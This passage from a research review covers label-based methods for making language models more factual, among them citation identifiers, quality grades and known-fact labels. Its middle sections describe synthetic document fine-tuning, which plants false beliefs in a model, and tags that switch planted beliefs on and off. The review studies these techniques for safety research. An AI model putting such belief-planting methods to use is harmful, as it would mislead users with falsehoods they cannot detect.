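The first term trains the model to answer, and the second trains it to name a document that supports the answer, so the identifier is an output label. The main test used the other half of the documents, which the model had read but never practised citing.

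Khalifa and colleagues, who allowed the model to produce only existing identifiers, found that the results depended on where the identifier stood in the documents. With an identifier after every sentence, the model's first choice of document was correct for 47.3 per cent of the questions it answered correctly. A single identifier at the start or end of each document worked poorly. An identifier at the end trains the model to predict it from the whole document, while a question concerns only one fact. Having the model recite the rest of the document after its answer, before giving the identifier, partly solved this problem.

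Since the identifiers contain parts of surnames, the model might have predicted them from the names in the questions. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with 352,000 pairs of questions about people who shared a surname, comparing the model's ten most likely identifiers for the two questions in each pair. The lists hardly overlapped, with an average similarity of 0.08 on a scale where 1 means identical, so the model was doing more than matching surnames.

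Learning to cite also seemed to improve the answers. On questions about the second half of the documents, the model trained with identifiers after every sentence answered correctly 88.8 per cent of the time, compared with 80.9 per cent for a model trained without them. Khalifa and colleagues conjecture that source-aware training ties the model more closely to its training data.

Their own experiment with random identifiers makes it doubtful that answers improved because the model kept better track of its sources. When they replaced the surname codes with random eight-digit numbers, accuracy rose to 95.9 per cent but correct citation fell to 39.8 per cent. Better source tracking should have raised both figures. The repeated identifiers also made the training text about 80 per cent longer, which could have affected learning in other ways. Putting an identifier at the start of each document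 led to much worse answers than the other placements did, perhaps because the model was trained on text that followed an identifier and the questions didn't include one. MeCo's cooldown on unlabelled text addresses a similar mismatch.

These identifiers also don't indicate which documents the model should trust. All the documents were equally true in their invented world. A model that could cite a forum post for its claim that water boils at 100 °C on Everest would still be wrong, but the reader would be more likely to notice.

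### Planting a false belief

Both experiments used arbitrary facts that contradicted nothing important. Testing whether a label can protect a model from a falsehood requires a reliable way to make the model learn falsehoods. Synthetic document fine-tuning does this. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and research papers as if a false claim were true, and a second model trains on them. Safety researchers use the method to study how a model behaves when it has a particular false belief.

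In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply models hold such beliefs. They planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. Some contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Others were plausible technical falsehoods or invented news events. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

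"Belief" here describes how a model behaves and what its internal values look like. The first of the three tests is for generality, meaning whether the model uses the claim in tasks that do not mention it. After planting the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, Slocum and colleagues had the model estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how long the ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. They also gave models practical jobs, such as writing code for a smart oven. Models that had trained on the documents generally applied the false claim in such tasks, although less so for the most absurd claims. Models that were only given the claim in a persuasive prompt also generally applied it.

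The second test measured robustness. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked them to find the error in a text, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Models with the claim in the prompt often abandoned it, while fine-tuned models mostly maintained it, except for some of the absurd claims. The model trained on the altered law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Longer reasoning made little difference. A second model seldom switched between accepting and rejecting the claim partway through its reasoning.

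The third test examines the model's internal values. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones, then applied it to the planted claims. In both fine-tuned and prompted models, the probe tended to classify the planted falsehood as true and the real fact as false, except for the most absurd claims. The prompted models gave up their claims easily, so passing this probe can't be enough to establish belief. A stricter probe, trained on statements that included other planted claims, detected most of the falsehoods, missing only some invented news events that the model had learned from documents.

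### Documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues then added warnings. In one version, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic text meant to make language models believe something false. In another, the notice also summarised the false account and identified the untrue parts. If models learned from text as a careful reader does, either notice should have kept them from believing the false account.

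The warnings weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the other claims. The model easily identified such a document as false when asked directly whether it was trustworthy, but this ability didn't carry over to what it learned in training. Results were similar when the false claims appeared in conversations instead of documents, with a warning in either the user's question or the assistant's reply.

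Subtler signs of reliability did no better. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents in three versions, where the people and institutions were real and respected, fictional, or absent, and found no difference in the model's belief in their claims. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some tests, but this also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

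The training data differed from that in implicit meta-learning, where a meaningless string was enough to make a model learn less. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model had trained on thousands of questions whose answers contradicted the definitions with the unreliable tag, so relying on those definitions had made its predictions worse. Slocum and colleagues' model was not penalized in this way for ignoring the warnings. Its training rewarded it for predicting the false text after the warning, and nothing in the data gave the true answer to a question without a warning. The experiments also differed in scale, since Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents repeating one claim and Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a short definition of each alias.

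Slocum and colleagues found one kind of label that did work. They trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a false account was true. The instruction included the account and labelled it as false. When they removed the instruction after training, the model did not believe the claims. They attribute this to training having changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same kind of instruction was less effective at the top of a document. It fully prevented belief only in the absurd claims, although it also lowered belief in the others on a test that presented the true and false accounts side by side.

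A label can also limit when a model mentions a claim without making the model doubt it. In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with the same short tag and mixed in ordinary web pages that had no tag. They masked the tag, which means the model was not trained to predict it. Without the tag and the web pages, the fine-tuned model kept bringing up its new "knowledge" in answers to loosely related questions. For example, a model that had learned a false claim about a drug for a nerve disease might mention the drug when asked about careers in health policy. The tag and the web pages together greatly reduced this habit, but the model still believed the claim. Its belief became weaker when the model was trained to predict the tag.

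Training on planted falsehoods may also weaken a model's general ability to distinguish true statements from false ones. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes an experiment in which a probe estimated the probability that a model assigned to each of 40 simple true and false statements. In a model with 8 billion weights, the average gap between true and false statements was 0.88 before fine-tuning. It fell to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on documents supporting one of three absurd claims, mainly because the estimated probabilities for the true statements fell. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations did not change the gap, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75. Unfamiliar text, rather than falsehood, could therefore explain at least some of the drop after training on the absurd claims.

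### Putting the false fact in the label

Sutradhar and Roger tried to plant beliefs that a user could switch on and off. In their experiment, they put a masked tag containing the false fact before each document. Synthetic document fine-tuning normally requires a new model for every claim, but they wanted a single model that would work for all claims and otherwise behave as before.

The share of answers that used an unseen fact without citing the tag rose gradually from 9 to 86 per cent. Sutradhar and Roger's 8-billion-weight model reached 65 per cent after training on 100 facts, and the share then rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of facts. The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which made the test easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the share was about 60 per cent after 4,000 training facts, compared with about 76 per cent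 on Sutradhar and Roger's own false claims.

The model also held the belief less firmly than models trained on thousands of documents about a single fact. When a user objected twice, it stuck to the tagged fact in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model and a higher share for the models trained on one fact. A larger model, with 27 billion weights, followed the tag about 90 per cent of the time, but it did so without mentioning the tag in no more than 20 per cent of cases, so it seems mostly to have learned to follow the tag as an instruction.

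For anyone who wants to use labels against falsehoods, it matters more what happened *without* the tag. When the training data consisted only of tagged documents, the tag confined almost nothing. Belief in the false facts reached 0.57 with the tag present, at the best learning rate. With the tag absent, it was 0.56 at the lowest of the three learning rates and higher at the other two. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.)

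Sutradhar and Roger therefore added ordinary requests, with answers from the original model. Some requests had no tag, some had an empty tag, and some had a tag containing an irrelevant fact. In their main mixture, conversations of all kinds made up 5.6 per cent of the examples. They also chose a low learning rate. In a short comparison, three rates produced equally strong belief when the tag was present, but only the lowest left belief at its original level when the tag was absent.

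The researchers tested whether the final model could still tell real things from invented ones by asking it whether each was real or fictional. Half were real, such as the mineral olivine, and half were invented, such as "orrenite". The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to "real".

| Model | Real things | Invented things | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
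| Trained on one false fact, without a tag | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained on many facts, each in a tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The model trained with the tag kept most of its ability to recognise invented content, while the models trained on single facts (the table shows their average) lost about a third of it. Both methods did little harm to recognition of well-known fiction such as Hogwarts. The tag may explain the difference between the methods, but their training data also differed. Each single-fact model trained on 10,000 documents about one subject, without the ordinary conversations and true facts included in the tagged model's data. A fair comparison would train a model on all of the tagged model's data with the tags removed.

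Some of the training's effect also leaked to untagged text, which the models' answers alone would not reveal. Sutradhar and Roger used a technique that translates a model's internal values into the words they most resemble, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten. For untagged false statements in the instructions, the average count was 1.74 in the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained models. Inside the tag, it fell from 1.46 to almost zero. Training had weakened the models' internal recognition of falsehood in their instructions generally, although the effect was much stronger inside the tag.

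The method does not transfer directly to a label such as "Source: forum". Sutradhar and Roger's tag contained the false fact itself, so a model could predict much of the document from its prompt without storing the fact in its weights. A source label does not contain the forum's answer, so to predict "100 °C" after it, the model has to learn what the forum says about Everest, and it might then repeat that answer elsewhere. Even including the fact in the label is not enough to prevent this, because facts from tagged documents still leaked.

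Most of the more successful cases included training examples that show how to answer when the label is absent. The questions in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' training data did this for the unreliable tag, and the ordinary requests in Sutradhar and Roger's did it for their label. The instruction to pretend is an exception, perhaps because the model could already play a role. So a developer who wants to keep the forum posts would do well to add unlabelled questions with correct answers, and to run an ablation to check that the labels still help.

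## Labels that grade how well an answer is supported

A source label describes where a text came from, but even a good handbook contains mistakes. Developers can instead grade each training answer for its faithfulness to a document, its correctness or the evidence behind it. This is a form of conditional training in which the grade replaces the source label. Developers include the grade with each answer during training, then put the best grade in the prompt at test time.

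Grades are easiest to define for grounding in the narrow sense, where the model's input has to support everything in the answer.

### Describing a house from a list of facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a house, its suburb and its number of bedrooms. In knowledge-graph-to-text generation, a model turns the graph into prose. *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (Hashem, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses data on 33,000 Melbourne houses, each with a graph and a sale advertisement. The advertisements contain many details missing from the graphs, so a model trained to write the advertisements from the graphs learns to make up such details.

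Hashem and colleagues wrote each graph as a list of short statements and compared the list with the advertisement using BARTScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness. They sorted the advertisements by score into three groups of about equal size, tagged "low", "medium" and "high" hallucination, and added the tag to the input. The loss is the same as for any input label, with the graph as the prompt, the tag as the label and the advertisement as the response. At test time, they always use the "low" tag.

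"Low" means only that an advertisement was in the most faithful third, so if all the advertisements are full of invented details, the "low" group is too.

The full method also used contrastive learning, which trained the model to give an advertisement and its paraphrase similar internal values, and to give advertisements for other houses different ones. The table shows how much each part of the method contributed on the house advertisements and on GenWiki, a larger dataset of graphs paired with Wikipedia text. The scores come from FactCC, a classifier that predicts whether a text is consistent with its source.

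| Training | Houses | GenWiki |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.5 | 79.9 |
| Tag only | 53.0 | 82.0 |
| Contrastive learning only | 63.0 | 81.5 |
| Both | 63.6 | 82.9 |

On the house data, contrastive learning produced most of the improvement, and adding the tag gained only another 0.6 points. On GenWiki, the tag alone did slightly better than contrastive learning alone. These ablations removed the tag but did not shuffle it, so they can't rule out the kind of gain that Fan and colleagues got from meaningless tokens.

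### The original hallucination knob

Hashem and colleagues took the tags from *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020). Filippova, who called the method a "hallucination knob", trained a small model, without pre-training, to turn the fact tables of Wikipedia biographies into sentences. By an earlier estimate, 62 per cent of the dataset's reference sentences contain information missing from the table.

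Filippova graded the references in two ways. The first measured the share of a sentence's words that do not occur in the table. The second compared two models, only one of which was given the table. A word counted as unsupported if the model with the table had predicted a different word and the model without it gave the actual word a higher probability. For example, if the table doesn't mention nationality, it doesn't help a model predict "French". Filippova divided each method's scores into five levels, each with its own tag.

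Human raters then judged sentences generated from 200 tables, each given as input with the tag for least hallucination. Coverage is the average number of table cells whose information appears in the sentence.

| Training | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Tags from word overlap | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Tags from comparing two models | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

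With tags from the two-model comparison, the model was more faithful and still covered as much of the table, because the details it left out were unsupported. Another model designed to avoid hallucination was rated faithful or mostly faithful 92 per cent of the time but covered only 4.1 table cells.

Filippova also tested discarding the bad examples instead of tagging them. A model trained only on the cleanest fifth of the data, as measured by word overlap, scored 76.3 for precision and 37.7 for recall on an automatic measure. A model trained on all the data with word-overlap tags scored 79.5 and 40.9. Tagging therefore worked better on this dataset than strict filtering, although a milder filter might have done better than the strict one.

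A single tag for a whole sentence is crude because the sentence can contain one wrong word among ten supported ones. A follow-up, *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021), therefore applied the control to individual words.

### Adding the topic to each sentence

Some true sentences are hard to learn from because they lack context. "He previously served as a U.S. senator from Illinois" is useful only if the model can identify who "he" is, and training programs often split documents in ways that separate the pronoun from the name. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, put the title of the Wikipedia article in front of every sentence. This topic prefix is also metadata intended to make a model more factual, although it doesn't grade the sentence.

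Lee and colleagues continued pre-training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia. In some runs they ignored the loss on the first part of each sentence, often the first half, because factual errors tend to come later. For example, "Samuel Witwer's father is" can't be false until the model completes the sentence.

They then had the models continue factual prompts. The error rate below is the share of names, dates and similar items that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The support rate is the share of continuations that a classifier judged to follow from a sentence in Wikipedia. All four rows use a sampling method that becomes less random towards the end of each sentence.

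| Training | Error rate | Support rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.1% | 10.1% |
| Wikipedia | 42.7% | 7.1% |
| Wikipedia with topic prefix | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Topic prefix, with loss on second half only | 23.6% | 17.4% |

Training on reliable text did not help by itself. Compared with that training alone, the full method lowered the error rate by 19.1 points and raised the support rate by 10.3. Adding only the topic prefix lowered the error rate by 15.1 points but raised the support rate by just 1.6, leaving it below the original model's. Lee and colleagues did not test the altered loss without the prefix, so the prefix's share of the gains might have been different if they had added the altered loss first.

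The full method also doubled the share of continuations with repetitive endings, from 7.2 to 14.4 per cent. Repeating a correct name lowers the error rate, but repetition doesn't explain the gain from the prefix. With ordinary sampling, which produced almost no repetition, the prefix still cut the error rate from 52.5 to 34.4 per cent.

### Correctness as one grade among several

A general assistant often has no table or graph that its answers must match, so they need broader grades. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives each response several grades, such as "quality:6, toxicity:0, humor:9". The method first trains a model to predict people's grades from a prompt and a response. This model grades a larger collection of conversations, and a second model trains on those conversations with the grades in its input. At test time, the developer or the user sets the grades. In an optional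 last step, the second model writes new responses, the first model grades them, and the second model trains on them as well.

Dong and colleagues used the predictor's grades even for responses that people had already graded. Some people grade more strictly than others, and some misread the instructions, but a predictor trained on all their grades applies one average standard.

In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected about 37,000 responses that people had graded from 0 to 4 for correctness, which the original grades did not include, as well as for helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. To get the top grade for correctness, a response had to contain no mistakes and cover everything the prompt asked for, so the grade measured completeness as well as truth.

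They used these data, together with existing grades for qualities such as humour, to train the predictor. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on conversations from Open Assistant, a dataset written by volunteers, and trained a control model on the same conversations without grades. The TruthfulQA score was the share of probability a model gave to the true answers among the listed options.

| Grades in training | TruthfulQA |
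|---|---|
| None | 49.3 |
| Open Assistant grades only (quality, humour, toxicity, creativity) | 53.9 |
| All | 56.1 |
| All except correctness | 54.7 |
| All except coherence | 53.8 |
| All except complexity | 53.7 |
| All except verbosity | 52.2 |
| All except helpfulness | 57.5 |

Grading improved the score by 6.8 points, but little of that gain depended on the correctness grade. Without it, the gain was still 5.4 points, and removing the grade for coherence, complexity or verbosity lowered the score more. The four Open Assistant grades, none of which is specifically about truth, raised the score by 4.6 points on their own. If the correctness grade worked by marking which answers were correct, removing it should have lowered the score most on a test of correctness.

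The model may instead have learned more generally to tell careful responses from careless ones, which almost any of the grades would help it do. Its answers in a separate test of conversation were about 1,190 characters long, compared with 600 for the control, so it had not become more truthful by saying less. Wang and colleagues took the higher score without the helpfulness grade as a sign that training for helpfulness can make answers less correct.

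The gain also depended on the data. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with Llama 3 70B, a newer model. In training on the Open Assistant conversations, grades again raised the TruthfulQA score, from 51.4 to 57.1. In training on a second dataset, which had 100,000 conversations, most of them written by strong language models, grades lowered the score slightly, from 60.3 to 59.2.

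This is consistent with the mixture formula. The Open Assistant responses vary widely in quality, so a model trained on them without grades learns a blend of good and bad. When nearly all the responses are good, grades add little information. The best score from training on the uneven data with grades, 57.1, was still lower than the score from training on the better data without them.

The human grades were more useful for TruthfulQA when Wang and colleagues used them for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely than the other. With the more helpful response in each pair as the preferred one, the score rose from 60.3 to 63.2. Reinforcement learning, with a model of the same human grades as the reward, lowered it to 56.3.

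### A model that writes its own grades

In SteerLM, someone has to set the grades at test time. *Self-RAG* (2023) introduced a model that generates the grades itself, so they are output labels. The model can search for documents while it answers, and it generates special tokens that mark whether it should search, whether a retrieved passage is relevant, and whether the passage fully supports, partially supports or does not support what the model has just written.

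According to *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), which uses Self-RAG as a baseline, a separate critic model first inserted these labels into about 150,000 training examples. The main model then learned to produce the labels along with the text, so it no longer needed the critic.

The relevance label comes before the text based on the passage and can influence it directly, while the support label comes too late to change the text. Self-RAG can still use the support label by writing several candidate continuations in parallel, based on different passages, and choosing among them partly by their labels. If one passage is about boiling water at sea level and another is about Everest, the model can draft an answer from each and keep the one with the better labels.

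This makes it hard to attribute Self-RAG's overall performance to training with labels. The system also reads up to ten retrieved passages per question and compares several drafts, and either could improve an ordinary model. To isolate the effect of the support label, an ablation has to keep the passages and drafts the same and ignore only that label when choosing a draft. Even then, better results with the label would show that it helps the system choose an answer, not that learning to write the label made the drafts more accurate.

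### A dial for accuracy

In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model released in 2023, to respond to a numeric grade. A user asks for a short biography and specifies the minimum percentage of its facts that should be correct.

The training data started as biographies of 450 people, which the model wrote without any target. GPT-4 split each one into separate facts, and Mistral estimated how likely each fact was to be true. The procedure then deleted facts, starting with the least likely, until the share that an automatic checker could confirm in Wikipedia reached the target. GPT-4 joined the remaining facts back into a paragraph. With ten targets, from 10 to 100 per cent, this produced 3,302 training examples.

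A stricter target therefore never adds a fact. Suppose the first draft contains 20 facts, of which 14 are correct. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, the procedure might delete five false facts and four true ones, leaving 11 facts, 10 of them correct. Accuracy rises from 70 to 91 per cent, but the reader gets 10 correct facts instead of 14. The unedited draft also serves as the example for every target up to 70 per cent, so the model learns very little from the lower targets.

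Gong and colleagues tested the model on people who were not in the training data. The table shows the percentage of biographies that met each target.

| Target | Original model, no target in prompt | Original model, target in prompt | Fine-tuned model, target in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% correct | 15.9 | 14.8 | 18.7 |
| 90% correct | 5.5 | 3.8 | 12.6 |
| 100% correct | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.6 |

Training made higher targets produce more accurate biographies on average, but more than three quarters of the biographies written for the 100 per cent target still contained an error. The settings are also poorly calibrated. A user who wants 80 per cent accuracy would do better to ask for 100, because entirely correct biographies also meet the 80 per cent target. Asking for 100 meets that target at least 23.6 per cent of the time, compared with 18.7 per cent when asking for 80.

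Most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from stating fewer and safer facts. Gong and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of facts and found that the curves for the fine-tuned model and the prompted original were close together. At the same accuracy, the fine-tuned model included only slightly more facts. That small difference could reflect better selection of facts.

That is still useful, since a doctor may well prefer ten facts with one error to twenty with six. Filippova's model, though, lost almost none of the information it was supposed to convey, because it had a table to work from and could drop only the details the table didn't support. Gong and colleagues' model had only its own memory and could not reliably tell which facts were correct, so it lost true statements along with false ones.

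Gong and colleagues write that frontier models also fail to meet such targets when simply prompted, but they report results only for Mistral. A current model might follow the instruction much better without special training.

### When the grader is wrong

All of these methods depend on the grader's accuracy, and errors do the most harm in noisy data, where grades could also help most. Suppose a grader judges 80 per cent of well-supported answers and 80 per cent of unsupported ones correctly. If half of the training answers are well supported, then 80 per cent of those with the top grade are well supported. If only a fifth of the training answers are well supported, the grader gives the top grade to 16 good answers and 16 bad ones in every hundred, so a model that imitates the top-graded answers perfectly gives unsupported answers half the time.

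Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because the model can learn the pattern. Filippova's word-overlap score treated "a yugoslav footballer and manager" as largely unsupported because those words were not in the table, although a reader could infer the man's occupation from the clubs and years listed there. Raters often used "mostly faithful" for reasonable inferences, and they gave that rating to 6 per cent of sentences from the model trained with word-overlap tags, compared with 14 per cent from the model whose tags came from comparing two models. The first model seems to have learned from its tags to avoid inferences as well as invented details.

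A test can miss such errors if it uses the same grader as the training. Hashem and colleagues used BARTScore both to assign the tags and to evaluate the results, so the FactCC scores are better evidence. The two measures can rank models very differently. On GenWiki, a rival model had by far the best BARTScore of the models compared but the worst FactCC score. Gong and colleagues likewise used one automatic fact checker both to build the training data and to score the biographies.

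Human graders make mistakes too. In HelpSteer2, agreement between annotators on correctness started at 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It reached 0.79 only after the researchers clarified the guidelines and excluded about half of the annotations. Even then, the grades for correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, so the correctness grade added little information beyond the helpfulness grade. Lee and colleagues found that their automatic support rate had a correlation of 0.81 with one careful expert's judgements, but only 0.47 with a majority vote of that expert and two crowd workers.

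Training a predictor, as Dong and colleagues did, can average out the differences between strict and lenient annotators, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share. If most annotators believe that water boils at 100 °C everywhere, the predictor will give the top grade to an answer that says it boils at 100 °C on Everest, and a user who asks for maximum correctness will get that answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results suggest that when a label is mostly accurate, its remaining errors influence the model more.

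An answer's grade also depends on the choice of categories. Self-RAG has a separate label for partial support, while *AttributionBench* (2024), a benchmark for automatic graders, counts partially supported claims as unsupported. An answer with one unsupported detail would get the middle grade in Self-RAG but the bottom grade in *AttributionBench*.

One way to avoid the problem is to produce bad answers on purpose. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) describes disabling the parts of a model that help it stick to a supplied text, so that its answers are unfaithful. The model is then trained on faithful and unfaithful answers, with tags marking which are which. No grader is needed to tell them apart, but some answers meant to be unfaithful may be accurate. At test time, the method compares the model's predictions under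 the two tags and amplifies the difference.

Other recent methods do not use tags. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that earlier methods for reducing hallucination give mixed results with newer models, and instead trains the model on pairs of more and less faithful texts. Si, Zhao and colleagues generated questions whose answers software can easily check and used reinforcement learning to reward faithful responses (*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, 2025). Their models improved on 11 tasks and outperformed GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. Both methods change how the model answers by default, so users do not have to ask for the top grade.

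## Labels that mark what the model already knows

A support grade measures how well the evidence supports an answer, but it doesn't account for what the model has already learned. Training on a true, well-supported answer can still make a model less truthful if the answer states something the model had not already learned.

*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training question about when John Estes was born, with the answer "1987". If the model has never come across Estes, nothing in the question points to 1987, so the best it can do is spread its probability over plausible years. With 50 equally likely years, the loss is ln 50, or about 3.9. If the model instead put most of its probability on "I don't know" and left a thousandth for each year, the loss would be 6.9. Training therefore pushes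 the model to name a year, and it may then do the same for any unfamiliar person a user mentions. A model that already knows the date can predict the answer by recalling it, so training doesn't push it to guess.

Whether an example is labeled "known" or "unknown" depends on the model, so the same answer can be "known" for a large model but not for a small one.

### Four degrees of knowledge

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested under controlled conditions the common conjecture that fine-tuning a model on new facts teaches it to hallucinate. They used a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They counted the model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer when asked. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples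 in the prompt. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question.

| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right with every prompt | Not needed | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right with some prompts | Not needed | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
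| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown examples. Every answer in these sets was true. The test questions were about other facts, so a fine-tuned model could answer them only from what it had learned in pre-training.

The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the rest. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the Known examples and few of the Unknown ones. At that point the Unknown examples had done almost no harm, since deleting them made little difference. The harm came with further training. After 50 passes, the model could reproduce every training answer, and its accuracy on the test had fallen, most of all where the share of Unknown examples was high. A simple formula fits the results well:

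`accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u`

Here k and u are the Known and Unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the set is Unknown, predicted accuracy drops by about 4 points when the model learns that half too. Measured accuracy for this mixture fell by a similar amount, from 43.0 per cent at its peak to 38.8 per cent at the end of training.

Training only on Unknown examples did far more damage. Accuracy on HighlyKnown facts fell from 95.6 per cent at the best point in training to 55.8 per cent at the end. The errors also spread to kinds of question not in the training data. For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming an organisation's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge.

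Fine-tuning data should include more than the facts a model knows best. A model trained only on HighlyKnown examples scored 40.5 per cent, while one trained on MaybeKnown examples scored 43.6 per cent. The second model was much better at recalling facts it half knew and hardly worse on those it knew well.

### A habit of guessing, or damage to memory

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with newer open models. Accuracy on well-known facts dropped by about 15 points as a model learned unknown facts, and stayed level when the training data contained no unknown facts. But the researchers doubt that guessing is the main reason for the drop.

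The test used invented facts about which country a place is in. The places had either names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", or codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the facts in both versions. With a million facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on the names and by no more than 4 after training on the codes. With 10,000 facts, making the codes progressively more name-like increased the drop in accuracy from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3. If the drop came from the model learning to answer regardless of what it knew, training on the codes should have caused it just as much.

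Kaplan and colleagues propose that new facts disturb stored facts about similar things. In their simplified account, a training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the model's score for an answer y to the same question about Milan by

`Δs_y = η × [u_y · (u_Greece − ū)] × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)`

where η is the size of the step, the k's are the model's internal vectors for the two places, the u's are its output vectors for the answers, and ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two places look inside the model. For Bergadena and Milan it is large, so the score for Greece rises for Milan too. For a code it is close to zero.

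This is good evidence that interference happens, but I don't think it rules out a habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right, so their experiments leave out people the model never knew about, such as John Estes. A model could also learn to guess only about codes, which would not affect its answers about Milan.

*PRISM* (2026) summarises research in which training on poorly stored facts made models attend less to the specific subject of a question. As a result, they gave a generic answer even when they had stored the right one.

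If new facts damage old ones, a developer can limit the damage without labelling anything. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalizes the model when its predictions drift from those of an earlier snapshot. This cut the loss from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On ordinary instruction data, where facts appear only in passing, it cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

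### Estimating what a model knows

Repeated sampling is the most direct method, but it takes the most compute. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to sort their dataset. When they used fewer than ten prompts per question, they misclassified more facts that the model could recall as Unknown. The method also needs short answers that software can match.

For longer texts, *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) splits each training response into claims. A second model writes five questions about each claim, and the model under study answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. Badly written questions can make the estimate of what the model knows too high or too low, because some give away the answer and others are too vague to have a single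 answer.

Uncertainty scores are cheaper, since they use the probabilities that the model assigns to the existing text. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, use a score called claim-conditioned probability. For each token in a claim, they collect the alternatives that the model considers likely, and a second model marks which of them keep the meaning and which contradict it. The uncertainty of the claim is

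`1 − Π [P_same / (P_same + P_contradict)]`

where the product runs over the claim's tokens. Suppose the claim is that water boils at 70 °C on Everest, and the model gives "70" a probability of 0.45 and "100" a probability of 0.30. The ratio for that token is 0.6. If the model is sure of all the other tokens, the uncertainty is 0.4.

This score is calculated for each token given the text before it, so a false conclusion that follows from an earlier mistake can look certain. The score also has no natural cut-off. Wu and colleagues treat the most uncertain quarter of the claims in a dataset as unfamiliar, so a quarter of the claims get that label regardless of how much the model knows.

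The probes in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* instead use the model's internal activations to predict whether an automatic checker would find a claim supported. One probe rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies, leaving nothing to train on. Claims that only the probes accepted tended to be shorter than those that only the checker accepted, so the probes may have responded partly to vagueness.

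Estimates of what a model knows can be too high when a name is familiar. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research on internal features that respond to known people and things and switch off a model's default refusal. When these features misfire, the model answers without having the facts. A probe that relied on them could label a person's birth date as known when the model only recognises the name.

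### Cutting unfamiliar claims or listing them

Developers can use an estimate of what the model knows to edit the training responses. In UNITcut, Wu and colleagues delete the unfamiliar claims and use a language model to join the rest. They then train the target model on the edited responses, which don't include the labels.

They fine-tuned two models on long, human-written answers to questions in seven fields, then asked the models for biographies and for descriptions of lesser-known things. Truthfulness, measured with FActScore, is the percentage of separate claims that an automatic checker could confirm. GPT-4o judged informativeness by comparing each answer with one from a reference model, ignoring whether the answer was true. The table shows scores before and after the cut, using the full dataset.

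| Model and test | Truthfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biographies | 50.2 → 70.5 | 15.6 → 10.0 |
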